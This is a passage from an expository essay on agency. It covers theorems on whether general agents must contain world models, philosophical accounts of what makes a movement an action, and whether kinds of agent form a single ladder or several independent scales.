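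The repair shows why varied goals matter. If the sign can show only the prices 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the robot needs to know only which of four ranges contains *p*, and two bits are enough. But M contains a belief state rather than a world model. It describes what the system is like but not what each action would lead to, unless we count the environment's rules as part of S and set tasks that depend on them.

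### Adapting to a changed environment

More recent theorems concern what would follow from an agent's actions. Richens and Everitt (2024), as summarised in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Such a model represents which things cause which others.

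Suppose the warning light at a level crossing is always on when the gate is down. A delivery robot can use the light to tell whether the gate is down without knowing whether the gate switches on the light or the light's circuit lowers the gate. Then somebody disconnects the light. If the gate controls the light, the gate will still come down, but if the light's circuit controls the gate, the gate may stay up. A robot that does well after many changes of this kind must have the direction of cause and effect right.

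An agent in an unchanging environment needs to know less. Richens and colleagues point out that it can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of light and gate is after each action. Almost any such set of probabilities is compatible with either causal direction. Their own theorem is about pursuing new goals in the same environment, which they conclude takes strictly less knowledge of the world than adapting to new environments.

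### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probability of each transition never changes. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and does not choose at random. Each goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, such as "go to the door and push it, then be inside", or a choice between several such lists. The *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest list. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

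They prove that anyone who can ask such an agent what it would do can work out approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Suppose that a sticky door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to find this out from the robot's choices. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press button A, then push the door on ten visits and have it open at most *k* times.
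- Press button B, then push the door on ten visits and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot commits to one of these by pressing a button. We ask for its first action with *k* = 0, then *k* = 1, and so on.

| *k* | Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 97% | B |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
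| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

An optimal robot switches from B to A at *k* = 3, so we can estimate that the door opens with probability 0.3 without ever watching the robot push it. Our estimate is less precise if the robot is less reliable. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, and our estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4.

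If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each visit to the door takes two subgoals and the button takes one, so fifty visits make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. Reducing this limit tenfold would require goals about a hundred times as deep. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same limit of 0.07 at depth 901. So even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

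The bound is weaker for rare events. If the door opens only once in a thousand pushes, the limit on the error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, which is five times the true probability. An agent within that limit could have failed to learn that the door can open.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent had learned from a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the shortest walks to 0.034 for the longest. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the method still worked. Because the agents had an explicit model and planned with it, the experiment tested whether the method could recover an existing model, not whether agents without one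 would develop it.

### Why one-step goals are different

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent has to achieve every goal in the next state, even perfect choices do not narrow down the transition probabilities.

To act well on one-step goals, an agent only needs to know which action is best for each set of target states. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling does, the agent should push, whether pushing works 90% of the time or 2%. The buttons in the longer task let the robot bet on how often one particular action would succeed, but with only one step, the agent can only compare actions with each other. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is equally good and an optimal agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities.

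Watt's governor is exempt from the theorem for a related reason. It has one job and can't be given a goal such as making the engine run fast three times and then stop. Brooks's robots are also consistent with the theorem if their layers serve a small, fixed set of purposes. The theorem counts against his broader hope that agents could achieve every kind of intelligence without learning a world model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Engineers don't necessarily have to build the model in, because training on many goals could produce one, as training on reward alone produced plans in the Sokoban network.

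The theorem also does not show that an agent that chooses badly lacks a model. An agent might know exactly how often the door opens and still choose the wrong button because it is bad at calculating probabilities over ten visits. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what such an agent knows.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. He first allows the agent to choose at random. We then have to look at which button it is more likely to press, and δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. The bound on the error is also looser. For fifty visits with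 P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

He also shows that simpler goals are enough. We can ask an optimal robot that does not choose at random whether it would rather bet that the door will open on a single try or that it will fail to open three times in a row. The chances are 0.30 and 0.34, so it bets on three failures. Four failures in a row have a chance of 0.24, so if we offer that bet instead, it bets on the door opening. From these two choices alone, we can work out that the door opens between about 28% and 32% of the time.

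Cifuentes then extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state, even those to which every state looks the same. A robot in complete darkness can press a button and then move at random. Given unlimited time, it will push the door as often as the goal requires, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens. The robot has to know how often the door opens to press the right button, although it may never find out whether it has succeeded.

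However, this result depends on how we state the goals. The robot's goals are about the door, which it cannot see. If they were about its observations, a robot for which everything looked the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of the world we could recover from an agent whose goals are about its observations. The result may also fail if the robot has to hurry, because moving at random is then no longer a good strategy.

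The robot in the dark room cannot learn from its observations whether the door opens 30% or 80% of the time. It can choose well for both kinds of door only if it gets that information from another source, such as its designer. The theorem describes what a competent agent must encode, but in some environments no agent could become competent through experience.

### Recoverable models and used models

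Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what it contains.

An engineer could give a robot a card for the ten-visit task that lists "B" for values of *k* from 0 to 2 and "A" for values from 3 to 9. By looking up each answer, the robot would make the same choices as an optimal agent. We could work out from the card that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time, but the robot never would. The card encodes a small part of a world model in the same way that an accurate successor representation encodes single steps that the agent using it never extracts.

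A defender of the theorem can reply that the card covers only one transition and ten goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no card could list the answers for all goals of even moderate depth. An agent that handled them all with limited memory would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a stored model is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect very general agents to use models, but it depends on storage limits, which are not part of the proof. For each transition, the proof needs only about as many goals as there are values of *k*, and these would fit on a card.

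An ascribed model is weaker still. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) argues that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. An instrumentalist may be content with that. The result of Richens and colleagues also guarantees accuracy, because the probabilities we recover must be close to the real ones. If we assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, right or wrong, the same questions recover that model and its mistakes, but we have then already assumed that the agent has a model.

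The robot with the card is like the delivery robot that followed a table of turns instead of a map. We could recover the same model from the card robot's choices as from those of a robot that computes its choices from a stored probability. The two would behave differently only after a change. If somebody oiled the hinges so that the door opened 80% of the time, the second robot could correct all its choices by changing one number, while the card would need five new entries.

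## When does a representation make a movement an action?

Even when a robot presses the right button, we can ask whether pressing it was something the robot did or only a movement that took place in it. The same question arises about people. A woman does something when she swings her leg to kick a ball, but not when a doctor taps her knee and the leg swings by itself. The two swings might look alike on film, so philosophers have mostly looked for the difference in what causes them.

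### Davidson's climber

The standard theory of action, also called the *causal theory of action*, goes back to Donald Davidson. It holds that a movement is an action only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. For Davidson, these states are desires and beliefs that make sense of the movement. A movement is an action if it is intentional in this way under at least one description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. She intentionally turns on the light but does not intentionally alert the burglar. Both descriptions apply to the same event, so alerting the burglar is still something she does.

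Davidson insisted that the reason for an action must be a cause of it, because people also have reasons that they don't act on. Suppose the woman who walks to the fridge for milk also wants more exercise. The walk serves both desires, but only the desire for milk got her out of bed. If we leave out causes, we can't say which desire was her reason for going.

Davidson also showed that being caused by a desire and a belief is not enough to make a movement an action. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. His intention to do so unnerves him, his hands go slack, and the rope slips out of them. His desire and belief make sense of the movement and caused it, but the movement was not an action.

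This is a *deviant causal chain*. In another well-known case, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew does act, since he drives the car, but the result of his driving is an accident. The climber's case is harder for the causal theory because the climber performs no action.

### Looking for the right kind of cause

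Requiring the intention to cause the movement directly, with no nervousness in between, doesn't solve the problem, because a long series of nerve signals always comes between an intention and a movement. We would still need to explain why these signals are acceptable and nervousness is not.

Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1979 that the details of the movement must depend on the details of the intention. If the climber had let go on purpose, he could have opened his left hand first, or opened both slowly, and his hands would have moved differently. Fear would have made them go slack in much the same way whatever he had planned. The proposal therefore correctly implies that his slackening grip was not an action, but Peacocke saw a difficulty. A neurophysiologist might read a patient's intentions from her brain and stimulate her muscles to match. The patient's movements would then depend on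 her intentions in every detail, yet they seem to be partly the neurophysiologist's doing. We could rule out causal chains that pass through another person's decisions, but we shouldn't rule out every chain that passes through outside equipment, because a paralysed woman who moves a robotic arm through a brain implant does seem to act.

O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, explains that other defenders of the causal theory require mental states to guide a movement as it unfolds. The climber's intention doesn't guide his hands once they begin to slip. This is probably the most promising of the three proposals, but it is harder to apply to fast movements. A tennis player has about half a second to return a hard serve, which leaves little time to correct her swing once it has begun. Her intention to hit the ball down the line also doesn't specify the angle of her wrist, so something else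 must guide the wrist.

Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right kind of causation, and suggested that his theory gives only necessary conditions for action. Even these conditions may be too strict, because he thought that having beliefs and desires requires language. On his theory, a chick that runs to its mother when she makes her food call would not be acting. The tennis player would be, since she intends to return the serve, but the theory explains little about how she controls the racket.

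### States that come to steer behaviour

Fred Dretske offered a less demanding account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A state inside an animal *indicates* a condition if the state normally occurs only when that condition holds. Dretske argued that when such a state has come to control a movement because of what it indicates, the fact that it indicates this helps to explain what the animal does.

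Suppose a farmer whistles whenever he fills a trough. A chick hears the whistle and enters a state that indicates food at the trough. The chick happens to run there and finds the food, and this reward strengthens the link between the state and running. If the state had not indicated food, the link would not have formed. When the chick runs to the trough the next week, it does so partly because of what the state indicates.

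If chicks run to the hen's call without having learned to, evolution built the link between hearing the call and running, because similar states indicated food to their ancestors. A particular chick would then run even if the call had never gone with food in its own lifetime. On Dretske's account, what the chick's state indicates therefore explains why chicks in general have the link, but not why this one runs. The tennis player's swing clearly counts as an action on this account, because years of practice have brought it under the control of what she sees of the server's body.

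Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, reaches a similar position from an argument about control. He argues that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its behaviour, and that it gains this ownership by learning. His example is a simple program that plays a blocking game. An attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program has to move the same way. At first the program has no information about what the arrows mean, but rewards for successful blocks gradually change its responses. It represents no reasons or intentions, but Räz credits it with a rudimentary degree of control and therefore of agency.

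Both accounts have the awkward consequence that a foal walking an hour after birth is hardly acting. Räz accepts this for people, who on his view are not agents at birth. Learning doesn't seem to be enough to make a movement an action either. If a puff of air follows a tone often enough, the tone alone will make a person blink. A state that indicates the puff now causes the blink because of what it indicates, though few of us would call the blink an action. Dretske could answer that he means learning in which an animal's movements bring rewards. But then whether a movement is an action depends partly on the kind of learning, and not only on the representation.

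### Describing and directing at once

The corridor robot's stored "left" could be both a claim about the reward and an order to turn. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that a hen's food call also has both roles, since it describes where food is and directs the chicks to go there. The call leads directly to running, so the chicks don't have to form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and infer that they should run. A state that only described the world would be useless to an animal that couldn't make such inferences, so Millikan considers representations with both roles more primitive than beliefs and desires.

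She does not require each animal to learn the connection. For her, a state's function depends on which effects of past states of that type explain why they kept occurring. If such a directing state is enough for action, the chick acts when it runs to its mother. The tennis player acts too, because her perception of the ball both describes its path and directs her swing, and small differences in what she sees directly change how she moves.

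Millikan's idea of function also suggests a reply to the climber's case. Intentions have the function of guiding an agent's muscles so that he does what he intends. People kept forming intentions because they did this, not because they sometimes frightened people into dropping things. The climber's hands open because he is frightened, which is not how such states are supposed to produce movement. The woman with the brain implant is a harder case, because none of her ancestors ever moved an arm like that. Millikan can reasonably say that new states get their functions from older mechanisms for learning and control, but this makes the right kind of causation harder to specify.

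The account becomes too generous if we use it as a complete test for action. Millikan mentions the reflex that closes the eye when something comes near it, which may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out. The state that triggers this reflex apparently describes an approaching object and directs the eyelid to close. Unless a blink is an action, a directing state is not sufficient. (Millikan doesn't claim that it is. Her subject is how representations can guide behaviour without inference.)

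Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations have both kinds of content, the core claims of function-based theories like Millikan's imply that *all* representations do. Having both kinds of content then could not distinguish the chick's state from an ordinary belief. One could give up some of those core claims and still hold that simple representations have both kinds of content, since the hen's call remains a good example whichever theory of content is right.

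### What guides the hand

In *Between Perception and Action* (2013), Bence Nanay argues that the last mental step before a movement includes a *pragmatic representation*, a perceptual state that represents the properties an agent needs to get right to perform the action. To pick up a cup, for example, a person has to represent its position, its size and roughly how heavy it is, though she need not be able to report any of this. Nanay adds that something must also move her to act.

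The chick probably passes this test, because it has to represent where the hen is to run towards her. The tennis player represents the ball's speed and direction, even if she couldn't state either as a number. But when a person turns her head, a reflex keeps her view steady by turning her eyes the other way, at a speed that depends on how fast her head is moving. The reflex seems to represent what it needs to move the eyes correctly, yet we wouldn't normally say that she performs this eye movement. If that is because the reflex lacks Nanay's other component, the one that moves an agent to act, then the pragmatic representation is only part of what makes a movement an action.

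Pragmatic representations are about the things an agent acts on. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that the motor system also represents outcomes, such as grasping. To show this, researchers have to separate an outcome from the movements that produce it. With normal pliers, a person grasps an object by closing her hand, and with reverse pliers, by opening it. Conversely, she can make the same grasping movement with or without an object in front of her. In studies of both kinds, some motor system activity varies with the outcome rather than the movement.

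This activity might carry information about outcomes without representing them, so Butterfill and Sinigaglia also consider what the motor system uses it for. The best way to grasp a heavy frying pan depends on whether the next step is to carry it or to empty it, so planning a grasp requires information about the next step. The motor system also predicts the effects of a movement and compares them with what happens. A human hand can move in more than 20 independent ways, so making predictions about a grasp is much easier than making them about each joint separately.

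Butterfill and Sinigaglia then compare these states with intentions. An intention directs an action to an outcome because it represents the outcome, causes the action, and does so in a way that normally helps bring the outcome about. Some motor representations meet the same three conditions, so they too can make a movement purposive. But they are not a type of intention, because they can't serve as steps in reasoning. A person can think about reaching for something on the far side of a valley, but she normally can't imagine the reach in the way that feels like moving her arm.

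The tennis player's swing clearly qualifies. For the chick, we would need more evidence, for instance that the same motor state occurs whether the chick runs, flutters or squeezes under a fence to reach the hen. If the chick only has a separate command for each movement, it doesn't represent an outcome of its running in this sense.

A new problem is how a person's intentions and motor representations come to agree. Someone who decides to pull a lever also needs motor representations of grasping and pulling that lever, and the match shouldn't be a coincidence. No one knows how the brain might translate between the two. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that it may not have to, because an intention may pick out an action by relying on a motor representation of it. Similarly, someone who says "follow this route" while pointing to a line on a map picks out the route without describing it.

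Motor representations seem like a good candidate for what was missing in the climber's case, since none of them guided his hands open. Chen (2025), in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, examines four theories that use them to fill this gap and describes the approach as widely disputed. A change to the climber's case shows why. Suppose that instead of weakening his hands, the climber's fear triggers a motor representation of releasing the rope, which then guides them open. His intention has caused a matching motor representation, which has caused the movement in the normal way, yet he still seems to have dropped the rope because he panicked. The accident now happens one step earlier, between the intention and the motor representation. The comparison with the map doesn't solve this problem, because that comparison concerns what an intention is about,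 not how it takes effect.

### Acting without representing

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt compares a spider walking across a table with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. The legs may make the same movements, but only the first spider is walking. For Frankfurt, this is because the first spider guides its legs, which we can see without attributing beliefs or intentions to it. An agent can also guide a movement without constantly intervening in it. A driver coasting downhill guides the car as long as she is ready to brake or steer if she has to.

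This explains why the climber's hands opening is not an action, since he does not guide them, and it applies to animals without requiring them to think. But mechanisms inside a person also guide some of her movements, such as the narrowing of her pupils in bright light. Frankfurt says that the mechanism, not the person, guides the pupils. He seems right about this case, but it is less clear what separates an animal as simple as a spider from its mechanisms.

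One answer ties agency to life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues describe a *minimal agent* as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them to meet a goal of its own. Even a bacterium has such a goal, to go on existing, and doesn't need to represent it. Current robots don't qualify because they don't maintain themselves through a metabolism.

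Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take the more radical view that something can carry information about a thing without representing it as being any particular way, and that much of what animals and people do needs no representation at all. Supporters of this approach often point to skilled activities, such as driving or improvising jazz. They say that explaining these by representations would require the mind to have an implausible number of very specific ones, and that a trained tendency to respond to the situation is enough to explain the skill.

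Some of this is persuasive, since a spider's walk may well need only a trained or inherited tendency to respond. The charge that representations overload the mind is weaker, at least for the hand, because a single representation of grasping would save the motor system from tracking every joint. The skills also usually serve some longer plan. A jazz musician doesn't decide on each note, but she is on stage because she agreed to play, and a full explanation of her performance has to mention that agreement. Planning for next week is very hard to explain without representations, for the reasons Clark and Toribio gave against Brooks's robots.

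Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, distinguishes the claim that psychologists need not mention internal representations when they explain behaviour from the stronger claim that the idea of such representations is confused. He criticises Hutto and Myin's arguments for the stronger claim and recommends the weaker one. The weaker claim is compatible with the causal theory as an account of intentional action, though not as an account of everything an organism does. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* argues that some accounts of action only appear to conflict, because they describe different models of explanation, neither of which fits every case.

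### Goals that undermine one another

So far the question has been what makes a single movement an action. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that to be an agent, a system must represent goals, work out how to achieve them, and have some way to stop them from undermining one another.

His example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends' respect. Suppose he takes an extra plate, which gains him 2 units of food but loses him 3 units of respect. An hour later he gives up a dessert worth 2 units of food to win back 2 units of respect. He ends up with no extra food and 1 unit less respect. Each choice made sense given the goal he had in mind at the time, but he would not have made both if he had weighed food against respect the same way each time.

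Instrumentalists about representation already require an agent's goals to be coherent, while realists have to add coherence as a separate condition. For example, one part of a robot might aim to keep a window open for fresh air while another aims to keep it shut against noise. If both parts have accurate models and plan perfectly, the window will open and shut all day. A realist would say the robot contains two goals, and the realist's account of content doesn't require them to fit together. An instrumentalist has no good reason to attribute either goal to the robot as a whole, because either attribution would make wrong predictions half the time.

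In a summary of the paper from April 2026, Shea points out that the need for coherence grows as agents become more sophisticated. An agent with many goals and many ways of pursuing them has far more opportunities to undo its own work than a thermostat, which has one goal and nothing for it to conflict with. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, which seems right, since he also considers substantial incoherence normal in people.

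His condition doesn't distinguish actions from other movements. The man at the buffet acts both when he takes the plate and when he gives up the dessert, and a climber with perfectly consistent goals could still lose his grip through fear, which would not be an action. The man's choices lack unity, which makes him less of an agent over the evening, but each choice is still fully his.

### Rich agents that do not act

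If a theory counts the chick's run as an action, it allows that an agent can act while storing almost nothing. If the chick simply runs towards each call as it hears it, it belongs near the bottom of the schemes based on memory, with the reflex agents. The climber belongs at the top of all of them, because he remembers the route, can work out what will happen if he lets go, can plan for tomorrow's weather, and has just formed an intention. When his hands go slack, he has every kind of representation included in these schemes, but he does not act. Classifying an agent by what it can store and use therefore doesn't settle whether a particular movement is an action, since that depends on how the agent's representations produce the movement.

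The same gap can appear in a whole agent. To distinguish intentional agents from simpler creatures, O'Brien imagines a bee that keeps flying towards nectar however much evidence it has of a barrier. She suggests that an intentional agent must be able to revise its information, have something like desires, and be somewhat independent of both its surroundings and the desires that biology or a designer gave it. A cat that abandons a pigeon when a dog approaches plausibly qualifies, even if it never thinks of the dog as a reason to stop.

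She then describes a computer that has states like beliefs and desires. In a certain informational state, it has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on that desire. The designer no longer determines what the computer will do, so the computer seems to have the required independence. But O'Brien doubts that the computer itself exercises control. Changing the odds to 50% would make its behaviour harder to predict but would not give it more control over what it does.

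## Do the kinds of agent form one ladder or several independent scales?

Most of the schemes described so far arrange agents in a sequence. Reflex agents come before agents with memory, Skinnerian creatures before Popperian ones, and immediate planners before anticipatory planners. Anyone who treats such a sequence as a ladder claims that each higher kind of agent has all the capacities of the lower kinds, and that these capacities arrive in one fixed order.

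The claim that the kinds of agent form a ladder is strong because it rules out most combinations of capacities. Four capacities that an agent can either have or lack combine in 16 ways, but a ladder allows only five of them (none, the lowest, the lowest two, the lowest three, or all four). A single agent that has a higher capacity without a lower one refutes a particular ladder, though reordering the rungs may fix it. But if one agent can remember but not predict, and another can predict but not remember, no order of these two capacities fits both agents.

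### From lizards to people

The psychologist Michael Tomasello sets out the fullest recent ladder in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He traces the lineage that led to humans, using living animals as stand-ins for extinct ancestors.

| Kind of agent | Ancestors and stand-ins | What is new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates, with lizards as the stand-in | Pursues a goal flexibly, and can hold back from acting |
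| Intentional | Early mammals, with squirrels as the stand-in | Considers possible actions and chooses between them before it moves |
| Rational | Early great apes, with living apes as the stand-in | Understands causes, and can reflect on its own decisions |
| Socially normative | Early humans | Forms joint goals with others and follows shared norms |

In Tomasello's account, new kinds of agent arise largely through new levels of control, which supervise the existing decision processes. This gives him a reason to expect the kinds to be nested, because an animal can't supervise a decision process it doesn't have.

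However, we would find a ladder along almost any single line of descent. Capacities appear along it in some order, and if none is lost, each stage has all the earlier ones. Tomasello's series could therefore be right about our ancestors without showing that capacities have to appear in that order. To find out whether they do, we have to look at other lineages.

### Where the tower branches

In his critique of Dennett's tower of four creatures, Godfrey-Smith says capacities form a tower if every organism with a later one also has the earlier ones. A tower can exist within an evolutionary tree, even if the later capacity evolves many times, as long as it appears only on branches that already have the earlier one.

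He finds this pattern at the bottom. Between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures he adds *Humean* creatures, named after David Hume, which can learn that one event predicts another. This is called classical conditioning. A 2013 review by Perry, Barron and Cheng found reports of it across most of the animal kingdom, including in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. The review found reports of learning from reward in fewer groups. These included bees, crabs and crickets, but not spiders or wasps, which can learn by classical conditioning. Every group that could learn from reward could also learn by classical conditioning.

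Godfrey-Smith attributes this to how little classical conditioning requires. Suppose one of a dog's neurons fires at the taste of food and another at the sound of a bell, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the dog salivate. At first, only the food neuron's connection is strong enough to make the third neuron fire. If the bell regularly comes with food, the bell neuron and the third neuron are often active together, which strengthens their connection until the bell alone makes the dog salivate. The dog can learn this without registering whether salivating did it any good, whereas a Skinnerian creature has to register the results of its actions.

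Some researchers doubt that the two kinds of learning are distinct, since a rat might learn that the experience of pressing a lever predicts food, just as it might learn that a bell does. Godfrey-Smith answers that learning this would not make the rat press the lever. A purely Humean rat could expect food after a press, but it would have to wait for the next press to happen.

Beyond the Skinnerian level, he thinks the tower probably breaks up, because animals can become more sophisticated in several ways:

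- *Abstraction.* Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes also choose the larger of two new ones, even when the smaller one looks more like the shape that brought a reward before.
- *Causal reasoning.* An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch might realise that it could shake the branch itself. Taylor and colleagues gave two-year-old children and New Caledonian crows a puzzle with this structure. The children found the shortcut and the crows did not.
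- *Copying.* Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can learn by imitation, though neither has much of a social life.
- *Mapping.* Honeybees find their way home after disruptions that should defeat simpler methods of navigation.

Imitation is worthwhile only if some animals in the population learn for themselves, but the imitator need not be one of them. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Alan Rogers in which imitators invade a population of Skinnerian learners. Suppose the right behaviour earns 10 points, the wrong one earns none, and an animal loses 3 points by learning through trial and error. A learner then gets 7. An imitator avoids this loss, and while imitators are rare it nearly always copies someone who knows what to do, so it gets almost 10. As imitators spread, they increasingly copy one another, and their behaviour goes out of date when the environment changes. They stop spreading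 when what they copy is right only 70% of the time. Everyone then averages 7 points, the same as before the imitators arrived.

Godfrey-Smith suggests, as a possibility, that bees can map, abstract and copy but have no rich notion of cause, that octopuses can map and copy but may have little use for abstraction, and that stingrays and tortoises may only copy. These examples fit a ladder of their own, from copying through mapping and abstraction to causal reasoning. They count against ranking all learning from others above the ability to test actions in one's head, but they don't rule out every ranking.

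Godfrey-Smith's stronger argument is that nobody has shown why an animal must copy before it can map, or map before it can abstract. These abilities also seem to have evolved separately in distant groups. The last common ancestor of stingrays and mammals, for example, lived at least 450 million years ago. Different paths may also lead to the same ability, since an animal might come to test actions in its head through causal reasoning, abstraction or both. He therefore draws a network rather than a strict tree.

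He is careful about the evidence, since it is hard to show that an animal *can't* do something. An experimenter may have used the wrong stimuli, and journals are less likely to publish negative results. He also accepts that a single innovation might underlie several of the branches. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues, for instance, that copying often uses ordinary associative learning in a social setting. If she is right, some apparent branches may be the same capacity used in different circumstances.

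### Scales instead of rungs

Another response is to give up on a single order and score each agent on several scales. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes five. An agent's scores make up its *profile*, and one agent can score higher than another on some scales and lower on others.

| Dimension | At the low end | At the high end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | We can usefully predict the system by attributing goals to it | It calculates the value of its actions from what they lead to and how good that is |
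| Autonomy | It starts to act without a prompt from outside | It relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer or its genes supplied |
| Efficacy (direct impact on the world) | It acts on a real or virtual environment while a human supervises and assists | It achieves its goals in the physical world without help |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
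| Intentionality (acting for reasons) | It has beliefs that it can combine with different motives | It can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

Only some of these dimensions concern representation. Intentionality involves it at every level, because Dung requires beliefs that have some internal structure and change with new evidence. Goal-directedness involves it only at the high end, where an agent represents outcomes and what leads to them. At the low end, Dung follows Dennett and requires no particular inner state. Efficacy is about what an agent can affect. Autonomy partly concerns where an agent's representations come from, but not what they are about.

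The planning dimension is harder to place because we can't tell from an agent's planning score whether it represents the future unless we also know how it earned the score. Dung counts reinforcement learning systems as minimal planners because they learn to take steps that earn nothing now but make a later reward possible. An agent with only cached values can do this. An ape that picks up a hook because picking up hooks has led to rewards before would qualify, even if it represented neither the apparatus nor the reward. It would not be planning in Gulz's sense, because it wouldn't construct a plan and test it before acting.

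Dung's scales are not entirely independent either. He argues that an agent needs at least minimal goal-directedness to score on any of the other four. He imagines a robot that chooses its movements at random. It might need no help to move or to affect the world, but it would have no goals for these abilities to serve. Apart from this requirement, he holds that the scales are conceptually independent.

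Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose seven dimensions of agency. They put representation first, meaning the capacity to detect and represent the environment, the agent's own state and the behaviours available to it. The others are goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They give a low profile on these dimensions to both a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room.

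These seven overlap more than Dung's five. Expectation combines representation with goals to assign values to possible behaviours, so an agent with no representations could not score on it. Autonomy is the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. Chai and Railton describe the capacities as interlocking. This makes sense if the aim is to explain how agents work, but it means that a high score on one scale partly reflects a high score on another.

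Other schemes leave representation out. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), for example, describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Two delivery robots could match on all four even if one navigated by a map and the other by a table of turns. One could also add a scale for how far an agent's goals avoid undermining one another, which Shea treats as a matter of degree.

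The four parts of another scheme are not scales at all. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, describes four ways to build an account of what an agent is, and takes three of them from an earlier framework by Sarkia:

- *Gricean modelling* starts with simple building blocks and adds to them, as in Grice's creature construction.
- *Analogical modelling* picks an exemplary agent, such as a human being, and uses it as a model for others.
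- *Theoretical modelling* applies a general theory without describing particular building blocks or examples.
- *Conceptual modelling*, her own addition, examines what scientists mean when they call a system an agent, and compares this with what the term means in the other three.

None of these methods is specifically about representation, but the choice between them affects whether we find a ladder. In a Gricean series, each creature is the previous one with something added, so the series is a ladder by construction. If we start from people, we may rank other agents by how closely they resemble us, and two very different agents could rank equally far from us. Van Lier recommends using all four methods without giving any precedence. This seems wise, since a ladder that appears under only one method may result more from the method than from the agents.

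### Four agents and four capacities

Comparing four agents on capacities described in earlier sections shows how a single order fails. The chess program is a conventional one that searches ahead using rules and evaluations its programmers wrote.

| | Keeps a trace of the past | Uses a world model | Represents future needs | Holds to a plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacterium | Yes, for a few seconds | No | No | No |
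| Desert ant | Yes, its direction and distance from the nest | Doubtful | No good evidence | No good evidence |
| Raven | Yes, including where it hid food | Probably | Disputed | Unclear |
| Chess program | Almost none | Yes | No | No |

The bacterium *E. coli* is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends reliably, so it compares the amount now with the amount a moment ago. If the amount is rising, it tends to keep swimming in the same direction. Chemical changes to its receptors store a record of the earlier amount.

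A desert ant wanders in search of food and then walks straight home, using a running record of its direction and distance from the nest. In 2006, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf lengthened some ants' legs with stilts before the walk home. The ants overshot the nest, apparently because they measure distance by their steps. If an experimenter moves an ant sideways before it starts home, the ant still walks the recorded direction and distance, and misses the nest. Its record is therefore a representation that can be wrong. But the ant can follow this record without representing where any other route would lead, so it need not have a world model.

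The raven's entries are the least certain. Ravens, like scrub jays, guard hidden food in ways that look like foresight, but an animal could do much of this without representing a future need if it had learned to value certain objects or actions.

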